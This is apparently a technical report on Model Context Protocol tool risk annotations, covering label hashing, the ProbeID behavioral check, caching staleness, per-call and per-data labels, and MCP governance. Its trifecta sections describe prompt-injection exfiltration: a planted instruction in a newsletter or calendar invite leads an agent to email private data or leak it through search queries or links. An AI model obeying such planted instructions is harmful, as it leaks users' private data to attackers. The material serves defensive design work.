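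A hash that includes annotations can also cause false alarms. If an author adds `openWorldHint: true` to a tool that lacked the field, the text changes but the meaning doesn't, because true is the default. A host can avoid this by filling in the defaults before computing the hash. It can also ignore `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` on read-only tools, where they have no meaning. If the host hashes the whole list of tools, a change in their order also changes the hash. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers return tools in a consistent order, according to its changelog.

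A host can apply a stricter label immediately, without approval. If a new label makes a tool look safer, the host should keep the old label until somebody approves the change.

### Version numbers, published hashes and changed code

Two MCP proposals would add version numbers for individual tools (SEP-1575) and published hashes of tools (SEP-1766). The changelog for the July 2026 revision lists neither.

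A version number helps when authors update it honestly, but an author can change a label without changing the number. Software can compute a hash of the definition automatically, so authors are less likely to forget to update it. However, a server that publishes its own hash can publish a new one along with the new definition. A hash is more useful when somebody else holds it, because if a directory published the hashes of the definitions it had reviewed, a host could detect that a server's definitions had since changed.

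A hash of a tool's definition doesn't reveal changes to its code, such as a change that makes `read_mail` delete newsletters. On a local server, a hash of the installed package would reveal the change, unless it came from a library outside the package. In *ProbeID*, for example, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reinstalled four servers at exactly the versions they had recorded, but three tools then returned differently worded error messages. This was probably because the servers' software kit accepts a wide range of versions of the library that checks inputs.

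### Testing behavior instead of definitions

ProbeID, the method in that paper, compares a tool's current replies with those it gave when it was last trusted. When a host admits a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 test calls from the tool's input format and records the replies. Before a later use, it repeats some or all of those calls and measures how much the new replies differ from the recorded ones, ignoring details that always vary, such as timestamps. If the difference exceeds a threshold, ProbeID refuses the tool.

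The researchers (a different team from the Chen, An and colleagues who tested security scanners) tried this on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with altered versions that had the same tool definitions but sometimes returned wrong values, so a fingerprint check would not have detected the change.

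| With altered servers | No check | ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned wrong values | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks that received wrong values | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success score | 100% | 100% |

The refusals did not reduce the measured number of completed tasks. This is weak evidence that the check is harmless, because the success score was also perfect when wrong values had reached 15 of the 16 tasks. The same model carried out the tasks and judged them.

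The number of extra calls is clearer. With the original servers, ProbeID refused nothing but made 135,111 test calls while the agent made 1,417 calls, or about 95 test calls per agent call. Recording the original replies had taken another 76,174 calls. In a run with the altered servers, a simpler comparison that scored each reply as identical or different needed only 8,412 test calls, and wrong values reached eight tasks. That comparison works better for calculators, which give the same answer every time, than for tools whose replies vary.

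All the wrong values that got past ProbeID came from two tools. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent has to create first. The test calls referred to matrices that didn't exist, so the original and altered tools returned the same error. The other tool converts units in batches. The software could generate only seven different test calls for it, and none of them triggered the altered behavior.

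Rare changes are also hard to catch. If a change affects one input in 20, 32 random test calls have an 81 percent chance of triggering it. Even if a call does trigger it, ProbeID may accept the tool because it allows for some variation in replies. In a further experiment, ProbeID accepted 14 of 22 tools with changes this rare, even with the full set of test calls. The team later devised a stricter rule that refused any altered tool whose replies differed by more than the tool's normal variation. But the rule also refused every legitimate update in their tests that changed a tool's answers. Each such update would need a new set of trusted replies.

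Chen and colleagues also repeated their test calls on 16 real servers for eleven weeks. Replies from seven of the 59 tools changed by more than their usual variation, although no server's version number changed. Three were weather tools reporting new weather, which doesn't make a read-only label false. Another three were the tools with reworded errors. The seventh recommends documentation for Amazon's cloud services, and its replies gradually became entirely different from the originals. The researchers found no evidence of malice.

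ProbeID is less suited to checking risk labels, which describe a tool's effects, because it compares the tool's replies. If `read_mail` started sending copies of messages to an outsider but returned the same text to the host, the test calls would miss the change. Test calls can detect some effects by reading data back. In one experiment, an altered storage tool ignored attempts to overwrite existing values, and later reads exposed this. The researchers recommend running such tests in a sandbox that resets to its starting state.

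### How long hosts keep an old label

Even if an author updates a label as soon as a tool changes, hosts may keep using the old one from a cached tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to include two caching fields, which McCaffrey (2026) proposed in April, with every complete tool list. `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which a host can reuse the list, and `cacheScope` indicates whether a shared gateway may give the same copy to other users.

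Suppose the mail server lets hosts cache its tool list for one hour, and a host fetches the list at 9:00. At 9:10 the author releases a new version of `tidy_inbox` that deletes old newsletters instead of tagging them, and correctly changes the label from non-destructive to destructive. A remote server runs the new code immediately, but the host can rely on the old label until 10:00, so for 50 minutes it may treat a destructive tool as non-destructive. If hosts fetch the list at random times, the average delay is half the caching time, or 30 minutes here.

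Under the July 2026 revision, a host can opt in to notices of changes to a server's tool list, which the server sends over a connection the host keeps open. The host can then fetch the new list immediately when it receives a notice. A host that doesn't opt in has to wait for the old list to expire.

A host may also fetch the list before it expires if there are signs that the list has changed. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* gives the example of an unexpected error reporting that a method doesn't exist or that the arguments are invalid. A new label causes neither error, because the call still works. If the host can't fetch a new list, it may use the expired one, so an old label can stay in use after the caching time ends.

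Shared copies of a tool list can spread an old label to many users. *Caching hints*, a page in the documentation for MCP's Python kit, warns that a gateway can serve a "public" list to anyone, even if the original request required a login. A company's gateway could therefore keep giving every employee the old label for `tidy_inbox` until its copy expires.

Server authors can prevent this by setting the caching time to zero. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* page gives zero as the default in MCP's PHP kit, although its example allows an hour for tool lists. With the Python kit, a host can also bypass its stored copy and request a fresh list, as an example from Model Context Protocol shows. A cautious host could do this before skipping an approval prompt, when an outdated label would do the most harm.

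### When people read the same field differently

The meaning of a label can change even when the tools work exactly as before. In December 2025, *Add open world hints for tools* (omgitsads, 2025) proposed setting `openWorldHint` to true on about 60 read-only tools in GitHub's server because they return text written by users. Hosts could then warn that the text might be untrusted and ask for approval before fetching it.

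The maintainers' blog post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) summarizes the hint as marking tools that "reach outside their local environment". This reading is based on where the tool goes, rather than on who wrote the text, as in GitHub's proposal. The two readings can conflict for a local tool that opens files downloaded from strangers. OpenAI's definition gives a third reading, which concerns publishing or leaving the user's account.

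The reviewer, SamMorrowDrums, asked whether GitHub's project boards could be open-world if they existed only inside paying organizations. omgitsads replied that the boards' titles and descriptions can contain any text, and that whether the content is trusted is a separate issue. Another commenter said the field already defaults to true in the schema, so the change should be redundant, but some hosts treat a missing value differently. The commenter preferred to set the field explicitly on every tool, including to false where appropriate.

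SamMorrowDrums considered the proposal good enough to merge, but it was still open in February 2026, and it is unclear whether GitHub has merged it since. If it has, a host that hashed the raw annotations would have found about 60 changed tools at once. A user who had to approve each one would probably stop reading. A host that filled in the defaults before hashing would have found no change, but if it treated a missing value as false, its users would have missed the new warning.

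Protocol versions help only partly when a label's meaning changes. Each request now includes the version of MCP it uses, so if a future revision redefined `openWorldHint`, a host could look up the definition for that version. But the tool's author might have chosen the value years earlier, and upgrading a software development kit can raise the version number without anybody reconsidering the label. The version number also doesn't show whether the author followed the schema's definition, OpenAI's or GitHub's. Adding a new field for a new meaning would be safer than redefining the old one.

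MCP's deprecation policy, SEP-2596, requires a feature to remain for at least twelve months after the maintainers deprecate it, which gives developers some time to adapt when the protocol itself changes. For example, the July 2026 revision deprecated "sampling", which lets a server request text from the host's model, so the maintainers can't remove it before July 2027. If they dropped `openWorldHint`, authors and hosts would have at least a year's notice.

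The policy covers features of the protocol, not individual tools, so the mail server's author can still remove `delete_mail`, change what it does or relabel it without notice. The policy's three states (active, deprecated and removed) describe whether a feature exists, and don't clearly apply to a field that keeps its name but gets a new definition.

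## Can labels capture risk that depends on arguments, data and other tools?

Even an accurate, current label describes a whole tool, while harm comes from particular calls. Deleting a message is riskier than reading it, even if the same tool does both. Sending an email is riskier after the agent has read a stranger's instructions than before. Contributors have proposed ways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to represent such differences, but in late November 2026 its index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the proposals for new annotations.

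### One tool that reads, sends and deletes

Suppose the mail server's author merges `read_mail`, `send_mail` and `delete_mail` into a single tool, `manage_mail`, with an argument called `action`. The label has to cover everything the tool can do, so it must use the riskiest value for each field, marking the tool as not read-only, destructive, not idempotent and open-world. Those values are also the defaults, so an accurate label for `manage_mail` gives a host no more information than an empty one. In the earlier inbox job, the user would again face 48 prompts, 40 of them for reading mail.

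SEP-1862, by SamMorrowDrums (Sam Morrow of GitHub), would let a host request labels for one particular call. The server marks the tool with `resolve: true`. Before calling it, the host sends a request named `tools/resolve` with the arguments it intends to use:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "manage_mail",
    "arguments": { "action": "read", "message_id": "m-17" }
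  }
}
```

The server doesn't read the message yet. It returns the tool definition with annotations that fit this call, shortened here:

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "manage_mail",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": true }
  }
}
```

The host can now skip the prompt and send the ordinary `tools/call` request. If the action were "delete", the server would return `destructiveHint: true` and the host would ask the user first. A host that doesn't support the new request falls back on the fixed label, which covers the worst case.

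In the first draft, the reply contained only the annotations. Another contributor, findleyr, pointed to the protocol that code editors use to get information about code, and warned against having several separate checks before each call. SamMorrowDrums therefore changed the reply to a full tool definition, so that later versions could add the required OAuth scopes or the price of a call. But a full definition also contains the tool's input format, and the reviewer connor4312 asked what a host should do if that format differs from the one the model used to write its arguments. One option is to leave out of the reply every field that can't change.

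### What the extra request costs

If each `tools/resolve` request took 50 milliseconds, the 48 calls in the inbox job would take 2.4 seconds longer, but the user would avoid 40 prompts, which would have taken four minutes at six seconds each. The proposal expects servers to answer within milliseconds. A host can skip the request if the answer wouldn't change what it does, such as when the user has turned off approval for that tool. The many hosts with no approval step would gain nothing from these requests.

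The larger problem is trust, because a server that lies in its tool list can lie just as easily in this reply, as the blogger gyorgy points out in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*. As with fixed labels, a host needs to trust the server before skipping a prompt based on the reply.

The request also sends the arguments to the server before the user can refuse the call. If a prompt injection has put a password into those arguments, a malicious server receives it even if the user then rejects the call. A host should therefore send `tools/resolve` only to servers it would already trust with the arguments. A fingerprint of the tool definition doesn't protect these labels either, because a server can change its replies without changing its tool list.

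Until hosts support SEP-1862, gyorgy recommends giving each action its own tool. This works well for mail, where the model can easily distinguish reading from deleting, but less well when the risk depends on information the model may not have. For example, Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, considers replacing one tool for reading GitHub files with `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. The agent would then have to determine whether a repository is private before choosing a tool. Ntousakis also describes an alternative in which a single tool returns the file and reports how confidential its contents are.

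### Labels on the data itself

Even an exact label for a `read_mail` call doesn't describe the message the call returns, which may be a newsletter or a link for resetting a bank password. None of the four annotations covers private data. `openWorldHint` indicates that a tool may return text from outsiders, but not whether a given result contains any.

SEP-1913, by SamMorrowDrums and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to results. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say it was prompted by gaps that GitHub and OpenAI found while running MCP in production. The host would combine the labels on each result with those it has already recorded. A March 2026 blog post by Dumbris, who writes about the MCP gateway MCPProxy, summarizes the rules for combining them. The examples in the table are for the mail server.

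| Field | What it describes | Example | How the host combines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sensitiveHint` | Sensitivity: low, medium or high | A password reset is high | Keeps the highest level so far |
| `privateHint` | Whether the data is private | Any message in the mailbox | Once true, stays true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the data may come from outsiders | A newsletter | Once true, stays true |
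| `maliciousActivityHint` | Whether there are signs of an attack | A message with hidden instructions | Once true, stays true |
| `attribution` | Where the data came from | The mailbox and the sender | Adds each new source to the list |

In symbols, if s is the session's sensitivity, f one of its yes-or-no flags and A its set of sources, then a result with values s′, f′ and A′ changes them to

s ← max(s, s′), f ← f OR f′, A ← A ∪ A′

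Sensitivity never falls because what the agent has read stays in the text the model works from. If the agent reads the password reset and then a harmless newsletter, the model could still copy the reset link into any later call. The host also attaches the accumulated labels to its later requests, so other servers can take them into account.

SEP-1913 allows a separate label on each item in a mixed result, such as each message returned by a search. These labels help only if the host can keep the items apart. Once the model has read two messages together, it can copy text from either one, so the host has to apply the stricter of their two labels to whatever the model writes.

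### A working version, and a rule that ran backwards

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a working system, built with GitHub, that uses two labels. "Integrity" records whether data is trusted, and "confidentiality" records whether it is public, private or restricted to a list of readers. GitHub's server can attach both labels to its results if the user turns the feature on, and an experimental mode of the coding agent Copilot CLI checks them before later tool calls. Text from a public repository is labeled public, and also untrusted because anyone can post there.

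The rules for combining labels are easy to get wrong. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, May 2026) proposed code for labeling the results of a search across several repositories. The code labeled the whole result public if any of the repositories was public. A host relying on that label could have let the agent publicly post text from a private repository. The tests passed because they checked for the same wrong label. A reviewer noticed the mistake, and the merged version counts as readers only people who can read every private repository in the result.

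Accurate data labels also take work to produce. For a search that returned 30 results from 30 private repositories, gokhanarkan's code had to send GitHub 60 extra requests, two for each repository, to get its visibility and its list of collaborators. A planned cache would reduce that number.

Most servers won't send data labels for years, if ever, so hosts need a rule for unlabeled results. A host that followed the logic of MCP's defaults would treat each one as both private and written by strangers, which would restrict almost every session after its first call. Microsoft suggests inferring labels instead, for example by treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. *APPA* (2026), a design for tracking data through an agent's calls, records a missing label as "unknown" rather than placing it somewhere between trusted and suspicious.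 That is more accurate, but the host's makers still have to decide what an agent may do with unknown data.

### The lethal trifecta

The main use for data labels is to detect dangerous combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

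To steal data through an AI agent, an attacker needs all three of untrusted content to carry instructions to the model, private data to steal, and a way to send that data out.

Willison argues that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the combination likely because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. MCP's maintainers cite a demonstration that combined a calendar server with a tool for running code on the user's machine. A calendar invitation contained the planted instruction, and the code tool provided a way to send data out. Sometimes a single server provides the whole combination. GitHub's server could read a stranger's post in a public repository, open the user's private repositories, and publish what it found there in a proposed code change.

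The mail server has all three capabilities in two tools, because `read_mail` returns both private data and text from outsiders, and `send_mail` can send anything to anyone. A host that records what the agent has read doesn't have to ask the user about every email. Suppose the host asks before every destructive call, but asks before a call that can send data out only if the session already contains both private data and text from outsiders. A user wants the agent to tell a colleague about a delay, send the accountant a total from the manager's budget, and then clear out newsletters, one of which contains a prompt injection. The middle columns show the host's record after each call.

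| Call | Private data? | Outsiders' text? | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `send_mail`: "Running ten minutes late", to a colleague | No | No | Runs the call |
| 2. `read_mail`: the manager's budget | Yes | No | Runs the call |
| 3. `send_mail`: the budget total, to the accountant | Yes | No | Runs the call |
| 4. `read_mail`: the newsletter with the injection | Yes | Yes | Runs the call |
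| 5. `send_mail`: the whole budget, to an unknown address | Yes | Yes | Asks the user |
| 6. `delete_mail`: the newsletter | Yes | Yes | Asks the user, because the tool is destructive |

The host should start asking for approval of `send_mail` calls as soon as the newsletter arrives. The tool's label is the same in calls 1, 3 and 5, and only the session's history distinguishes them. Codex's rule considers each tool alone, so Codex would ask for approval of all three calls and the deletion.

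The result depends on labels for individual messages. If the host had only the tool's `openWorldHint`, it would record that outsiders' text was present after the first use of `read_mail` and would prompt the user about the accountant's email too. If it checked only which tools the user had connected, it would find all three capabilities before the first call and prompt the user about every email. Labels based on the sender can still be wrong, since the manager may have pasted a stranger's text into the budget.

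The host only limits what can happen if the model follows the planted instruction. The instruction is still in the text the model reads, and these limits don't make the model less likely to follow it.

### Ways out that look like reading

An agent can send data out by email, but Willison notes that it can also do so through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. A web search is read-only under MCP's schema, but it sends the query to the search company, and a model under prompt injection could put the budget in that query.

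The existing annotations can capture part of this risk. Microsoft suggests always allowing read-only, closed-world tools, but allowing read-only, open-world tools only if all their arguments are public. Under this rule, the agent could search for train times after reading the budget only if the host could tell that the query didn't come from the budget. If the host kept a single label for the whole session, every search after the agent read the budget would count as private.

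Without a label for private data, hosts and gateways need a substitute. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) explains how MCPProxy could detect the trifecta from the existing annotations by treating any tool not labeled read-only as having access to private data. This misses `read_mail`, which is correctly labeled read-only but returns the most private data on the server. Microsoft uses the user's login, which is a better indicator.

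A host that checks only for the trifecta will also miss leaks that involve no attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that spread passwords and keys from one server to another while carrying out a task, by combining read and write permissions that look harmless. In the mail example, the host let the agent send the budget total without asking, so if the model had picked the wrong address for the accountant, the total would have gone to a stranger.

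### Sessions that only become more restricted

Because flags never reset, a long session eventually needs approval for everything that could send data out. Suppose one message in ten contains text from an outsider, a far lower share than in real mailboxes, and the agent reads messages in random order. The chance that the session is still free of such text after n messages is 0.9ⁿ, or 35 percent after ten messages, 12 percent after 20 and 1.5 percent after 40. In the inbox job, where the agent reads 40 messages and sends two replies, tracking the session would probably save no prompts unless the agent sent the replies early.

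Some designs restrict the session even sooner. Ntousakis built a gateway, SAMOS, that labels each tool's data as high or low in confidentiality. Once an agent has read public content, SAMOS blocks it from reading private data, even if the agent never tries to send anything. Ntousakis tested this on one case, a known attack on GitHub's server, and it stopped the attack. But the rule would also stop an agent that had read a public bug report from looking for the cause in a private repository, which is a common reason to give a coding agent access to both.

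More detailed labels can reduce the number of prompts. In Microsoft's example, a user named Alex asks an agent to answer mail from two colleagues. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has asked about it without being allowed to see it. The only person who can read both messages is Alex:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The host therefore asks before sending Marco a reply based on them. If Priya had copied Marco on the preview, Alex and Marco would be the readers in common, and the agent could reply without a prompt. With a yes-or-no flag for private data, the host couldn't tell the two situations apart. It would either ask both times or miss the leak, since neither message came from an attacker.

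Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that calls the tools. Microsoft's kit for building agents can store an untrusted message in a variable and have a separate, quarantined model answer questions about it. If the answer can only be a date or a yes or no, it has little room for an injected instruction. But the agent may do worse on tasks that need the full message, and the host has to run a second model.

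A host could also start a new session for each task. This clears the flags legitimately, because the new session contains none of the old text, but the agent also loses anything useful it had learned. In the mail example, the agent could clear out the newsletters in one session and handle the budget in another. Someone has to divide the work beforehand, and a user who thinks of the job as "do my email" probably won't.

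### The other proposals

In February 2025, a month before MCP adopted its tool annotations, bilby91 (2025) proposed a "sensitive" flag in *Add sensitive flag for the Tool*, after first considering one that only required confirmation. Several later proposals are similar. In the table, a "proposal" becomes a "draft" once it has a maintainer to sponsor it.

| Proposal | What it would add | Latest status |
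|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Labels for a particular call | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Labels on results, carried through the session | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of annotations for company policies and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Preferences about which model should use a tool | Draft |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint`, a field about trust | Proposal in March 2026 |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint`, a field about secret data | Proposal in March 2026 |
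| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint`, a field about unsafe results | Proposal in March 2026 |
| Discussion #2382 | `sensitiveHint`, `egressHint` and `reversibleHint` | Suggestion, March 2026 |

Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of the group that discusses the four proposals, lists them as drafts. In Discussion #2382, `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle private data, and `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out of the system. Together with a label for untrusted results, these two labels would cover the trifecta. `reversibleHint` would mark effects that someone can undo, such as moving a message to the trash. The four current fields can't express this.

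### Five questions for a new annotation

In March 2026 the MCP maintainers suggested five questions for judging such proposals. The table applies them to `egressHint` and `reversibleHint`.

| Question | `egressHint` | `reversibleHint` |
|---|---|---|
| What would a host do differently? | Ask before sending, once the session contains private data and outsiders' text | Skip the prompt, or offer to undo the action afterwards |
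| Does it need trust to be useful? | Not as a warning; only if the host relies on "false" | Yes, because "true" removes a prompt |
| Could a private field do the job? | Only for a trial, since users combine servers from many authors | Only for a trial, or inside one company |
| Does it help with combinations of tools? | Yes, it identifies the way out | Somewhat: a host could do the reversible step of a task first |
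| Is it a hint or a guarantee? | A hint, backed by network controls where leaks would be serious | Closer to a guarantee |

`egressHint` does well on all five, but its weak point is its definition. A call to any remote server sends the arguments to whoever runs that server. If that counted, nearly every remote tool would have the label and it would be useless. The definition would have to cover only data that goes beyond that server, as an email does, and authors would need guidance on whether a search query qualifies.

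A host could use `reversibleHint` to skip the confirmation prompt for deletions that can be undone, but if the label is wrong, the user finds out only after the data is gone. The maintainers advise that if an annotation's usefulness depends on its being true, the proposal belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A mail server, for example, could give the agent a tool that moves messages to the trash but none that deletes them permanently.

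The hardest question for broad proposals may be what a host would do with their annotations. The maintainer Jonathan Hefner raised this question about an early draft of SEP-1984, finding the answer unclear.

### A few labels or many?

The maintainers say that, among MCP's users, developers of autonomous agents barely notice annotations, while companies that adopt agents want many more of them. In a review comment that Dumbris quotes, Morrow calls this a "schism" between enterprises and "autonomy maximalists".

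The argument for a small set is mostly about adoption. Few hosts act on the four existing fields, and many tool authors leave them out. More fields would give authors more to fill in and get wrong, without making any host read them. Adding three optional yes-or-no fields would raise the number of possible combinations of values from 3⁴ = 81 to 3⁷ = 2,187. Authors and hosts already disagree about what `openWorldHint` means, and they could disagree about each new field too. The maintainers have deliberately kept the set small. When a contributor proposed `taskHint`, the maintainers put that information in a different part of the tool definition because it described how a tool runs rather than what it does.

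Companies can reasonably reply that their rules are about particular kinds of data. A clinic might let an agent email patients their appointment times but not their diagnoses. Both are private, so a single `privateHint` would make the host stop both emails or neither. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted a trial implementation of SEP-1913 to an experimental MCP repository. It has separate categories for health records, personal details, financial data and credentials. It also describes where data comes from and goes to, and how serious a tool's outcome could be. Its main example is a clinic's server with eight labeled tools. Companies are also better placed to use such detail, because they often run the servers themselves and can trust the labels.

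A company that runs both the host and the server doesn't need a public standard for its own categories, since it can put them in private fields. It needs one when it buys servers from outside vendors, who then have to know which categories it cares about. A rule for the trifecta would need only three labels, two on data (private, and written by outsiders) and one on tools (can send data out). Each would change a decision that a host makes, which is a stronger case than anyone has made for the broader sets of labels.

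Microsoft and GitHub already put their data labels in a private field, which is how the maintainers recommend testing an idea before proposing it. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal based on these labels. GitHub is also involved in SEP-1913, which uses different fields for much the same facts. It has `privateHint` and `openWorldHint` where the Microsoft scheme has confidentiality and integrity. If MCP adopted one scheme and large servers kept sending the other, hosts would have to translate between them, as they already do between MCP's annotations and other platforms' labels.

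## Who sets the labels, and who can make them accurate?

MCP's core maintainers, a small group, decide which labels exist and what they mean. They would decide whether MCP adopts either SEP-1913 or the data labels that Microsoft and GitHub already use. They don't check whether each tool's author has filled in the labels correctly, so anyone willing to do that, such as a directory or an auditor, has to take it on.

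### How a label gets into MCP

A new annotation changes the schema, so it needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol project, someone with an idea for a new hint would have to:

1. Persuade a working group, a team that develops one part of the specification, to sponsor the proposal. The core maintainers can also sponsor one, but rarely do.
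2. Build a working prototype. A design document without code isn't enough.
3. Present the proposal to the core maintainers, who vote on it over seven days.
4. If they accept it, write the specification text and schema changes for the sponsor to verify.

To be accepted, a proposal needs yes votes from more than half of all core maintainers. Those who are absent or abstain count toward the total. The project's governance page lists eight people with a vote, so a proposal needs five yes votes. If four vote yes and nobody votes no, it goes back to draft.

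In November 2025, *PR-Based SEP Workflow* (Cooper and Soria Parra, 2025) allowed any one maintainer to sponsor a proposal. Older proposals remain valid, but each now needs the backing of a working group or the core maintainers before its next formal review. These include the draft proposals for new labels, among them SEP-1862 and SEP-1913.

Clarifications and new examples don't need an SEP and can go through ordinary code review, but anything controversial, or with several plausible designs, needs the full SEP process. A sentence explaining that a tool can write to an access log and still count as read-only might pass as a clarification. A rule on whether payments are "destructive" probably wouldn't, because people disagree about it and either answer would make some existing labels wrong.

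Label proposals also compete for the maintainers' time. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 16, 2026, lists five priority areas and says other proposals face "a longer queue and a higher bar". None of its planned work concerns risk labels. Its "primitive annotations" item covers fields that describe the intended audience and priority of a piece of content. Most developers haven't adopted those fields, and the maintainers may deprecate them if they prove not to be useful. New risk labels could also be deprecated if hosts ignored them.

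The release schedule makes an early change unlikely. Delimarsky and Soria Parra explain that every proposal must be final two and a half months before its release, so the deadline for the March 30, 2027 release is mid-January. Unless a working group takes up one of the label proposals within weeks, the earliest release that could include it is planned for September 28, 2027.

### A group that can only recommend

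The Tool Annotations Interest Group discusses these proposals, but it can't adopt or sponsor them. Interest groups work by rough consensus, and their output is non-binding under the Model Context Protocol's group rules. If no working group covers labels, the interest group can start one, and that working group could then sponsor a proposal.

The group's charter, dated April 20, 2026, lists eight members. Three work at GitHub, two at Microsoft (which owns GitHub), and one each at OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The two leaders, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, wrote SEP-1913 together, and Morrow also wrote SEP-1862. Two of the four proposals on the group's agenda therefore come from the people who run its discussions. That is common in open-source projects, where the people who care most about a problem tend to do the work, but it makes outside criticism more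 important.

Anyone can join the group's Discord channel, and the maintainers also mentioned participants from Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in their March blog post. But the charter lists nobody from a university or consumer organization, and no independent security reviewer.

The group doesn't seem to have published any recommendations since July 2026. In late November, the group's Model Context Protocol page still had the same open questions as in April, and its only resources were the March blog post and a code repository. Ecosyste.ms' *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026), an index entry for that repository, showed a last change on June 10, but the index dates from mid-June, so it can't show later work. Interest groups aren't required to report, and members may be discussing the proposals on Discord.

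### Who has a vote

Core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) hold their seats as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The governance proposal, SEP-932, adopted this rule so that decisions would put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests. Some maintainers still work at AI companies. David Soria Parra, one of the two lead maintainers, co-created MCP at Anthropic. The other lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky, and the core maintainer Peter Alexander also work there, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* and the March blog post. Nick Cooper, another core maintainer, works at OpenAI.

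The lead maintainers have more power than their two votes give them. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance page, they can veto any decision, they appoint and remove core maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Such a change needs approval from two thirds of the core maintainers, currently six of the eight, and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that serves as MCP's legal home.

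Justin Spahr-Summers and Basil Hosmer, who questioned in the original debate whether hosts could trust annotations, are both now emeritus and can't vote.

The Agentic AI Foundation houses MCP, but its Technical Committee doesn't vote on SEPs. The committee has one representative from each of the foundation's eight Platinum members and sets the requirements for projects that want to join, according to the foundation. The foundation had 190 member organizations by May 2026, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) mentions government agencies, national laboratories and universities among the latest to join. Membership doesn't give any of them a vote on what `destructiveHint` means, so a university that wants to influence the definition would do better to send someone to the working groups.

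### Private fields and extensions

A company that doesn't want to wait for a new core annotation can put its label in a private field, under a prefix it controls. Nobody has to approve the field, but off-the-shelf hosts won't read it.

A private field can be the first step towards a standard. OpenAI used one called `openai/outputTemplate` to connect a tool to a visual interface in ChatGPT. MCP Apps, an official MCP extension for such interfaces, now has a field for the same purpose. OpenAI recommends the standard field and keeps the old name as an alias. But if an app sends users to outside websites through ChatGPT's link function, its developer must still list the trusted sites in an OpenAI field, because the standard has no equivalent.

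An extension is an optional addition to MCP with a published specification. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, it starts as experimental and normally moves to beta, which requires an SEP and an implementation in one of MCP's official software kits. To become stable, it needs a second SEP, a test scenario, and two independent implementations that work together, one for hosts and one for servers. The core maintainers can also move it into the core specification.

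The requirement for a host implementation is useful for risk labels. A new label could become a stable extension only after somebody built a host that supports it, so authors wouldn't fill in a field that no software reads. The interest group could start an experimental extension without an SEP, and its repository already has the right form for one.

An extension also lets a host and a server check whether they support the same labels. In each request, the host declares which extensions it supports, and the server can adapt its reply. For example, a clinic's server could refuse to work with hosts that don't declare support for its labels on health records. But a host that declares support might not interpret the labels correctly, or might ignore them.

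The main weakness of extensions is that they may not be widely adopted. They are off by default, and the makers of software development kits can choose which ones to support. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, objects that no host has to support any of them, which leaves a changing set of capabilities on top of a stable core. One host might therefore recognize the `egressHint` label and another might not, even though both comply fully with MCP.

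| | Private field | Extension | Core annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Nobody | Nobody at first; the core maintainers from beta onwards | The core maintainers |
| Which hosts understand it | Those whose makers know the field | Those that turn the extension on | Potentially all, once they adopt the new revision |
| Can a server tell whether a host understands it? | Only by private arrangement | Yes, from the host's declaration | Only from the protocol version |
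| Who can change its meaning | Whoever owns the prefix | The extension's maintainers | The core maintainers, through an SEP |
| Earliest use | Immediately | Immediately, as an experiment | The next release with room for it |

SEP-1913 seems well suited to being an extension, because its labels are useful only if the host tracks them throughout a session. A host that doesn't track them loses nothing by not receiving them. But `reversibleHint` is a single true-or-false value that a host could use with little new code, so the work of setting up an extension might outweigh the benefit.

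### Why an author might not bother

None of these routes makes server authors fill in the labels correctly. Labeling a small server takes only a few minutes, but authors gain nothing from it if hosts ignore the labels, as most hosts in Yao and colleagues' study do.

Tool authors do respond when a host uses the labels. A GitHub feature request, *MCP plugin*, concerns Payload, a system for managing website content. Payload's MCP plugin automatically creates tools for finding, creating, updating and deleting content, but developers had no way to label them. According to the request, claude.ai uses the labels to group tools and to decide when to ask for confirmation. Without them, it could not distinguish a Payload deletion tool from a search tool.

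Directories can create a stronger incentive because they control access to users. OpenAI, for example, reviews apps submitted to ChatGPT and requires three of the four labels. But an author can easily satisfy a requirement to fill in a field by entering a wrong value. The table shows what an author who cares only about saving effort would do under different rules.

| Rule | Cost of leaving labels out | Easiest response |
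|---|---|---|
| Hosts ignore labels | None | Leave them out |
| Hosts ask about every unlabeled tool | Users complain about prompts | Mark every tool read-only |
| A directory requires labels but doesn't test them | The directory rejects the server | Copy values from another server |
| A directory tests labels and removes servers with false ones | The directory rejects the server | Label the tools accurately |

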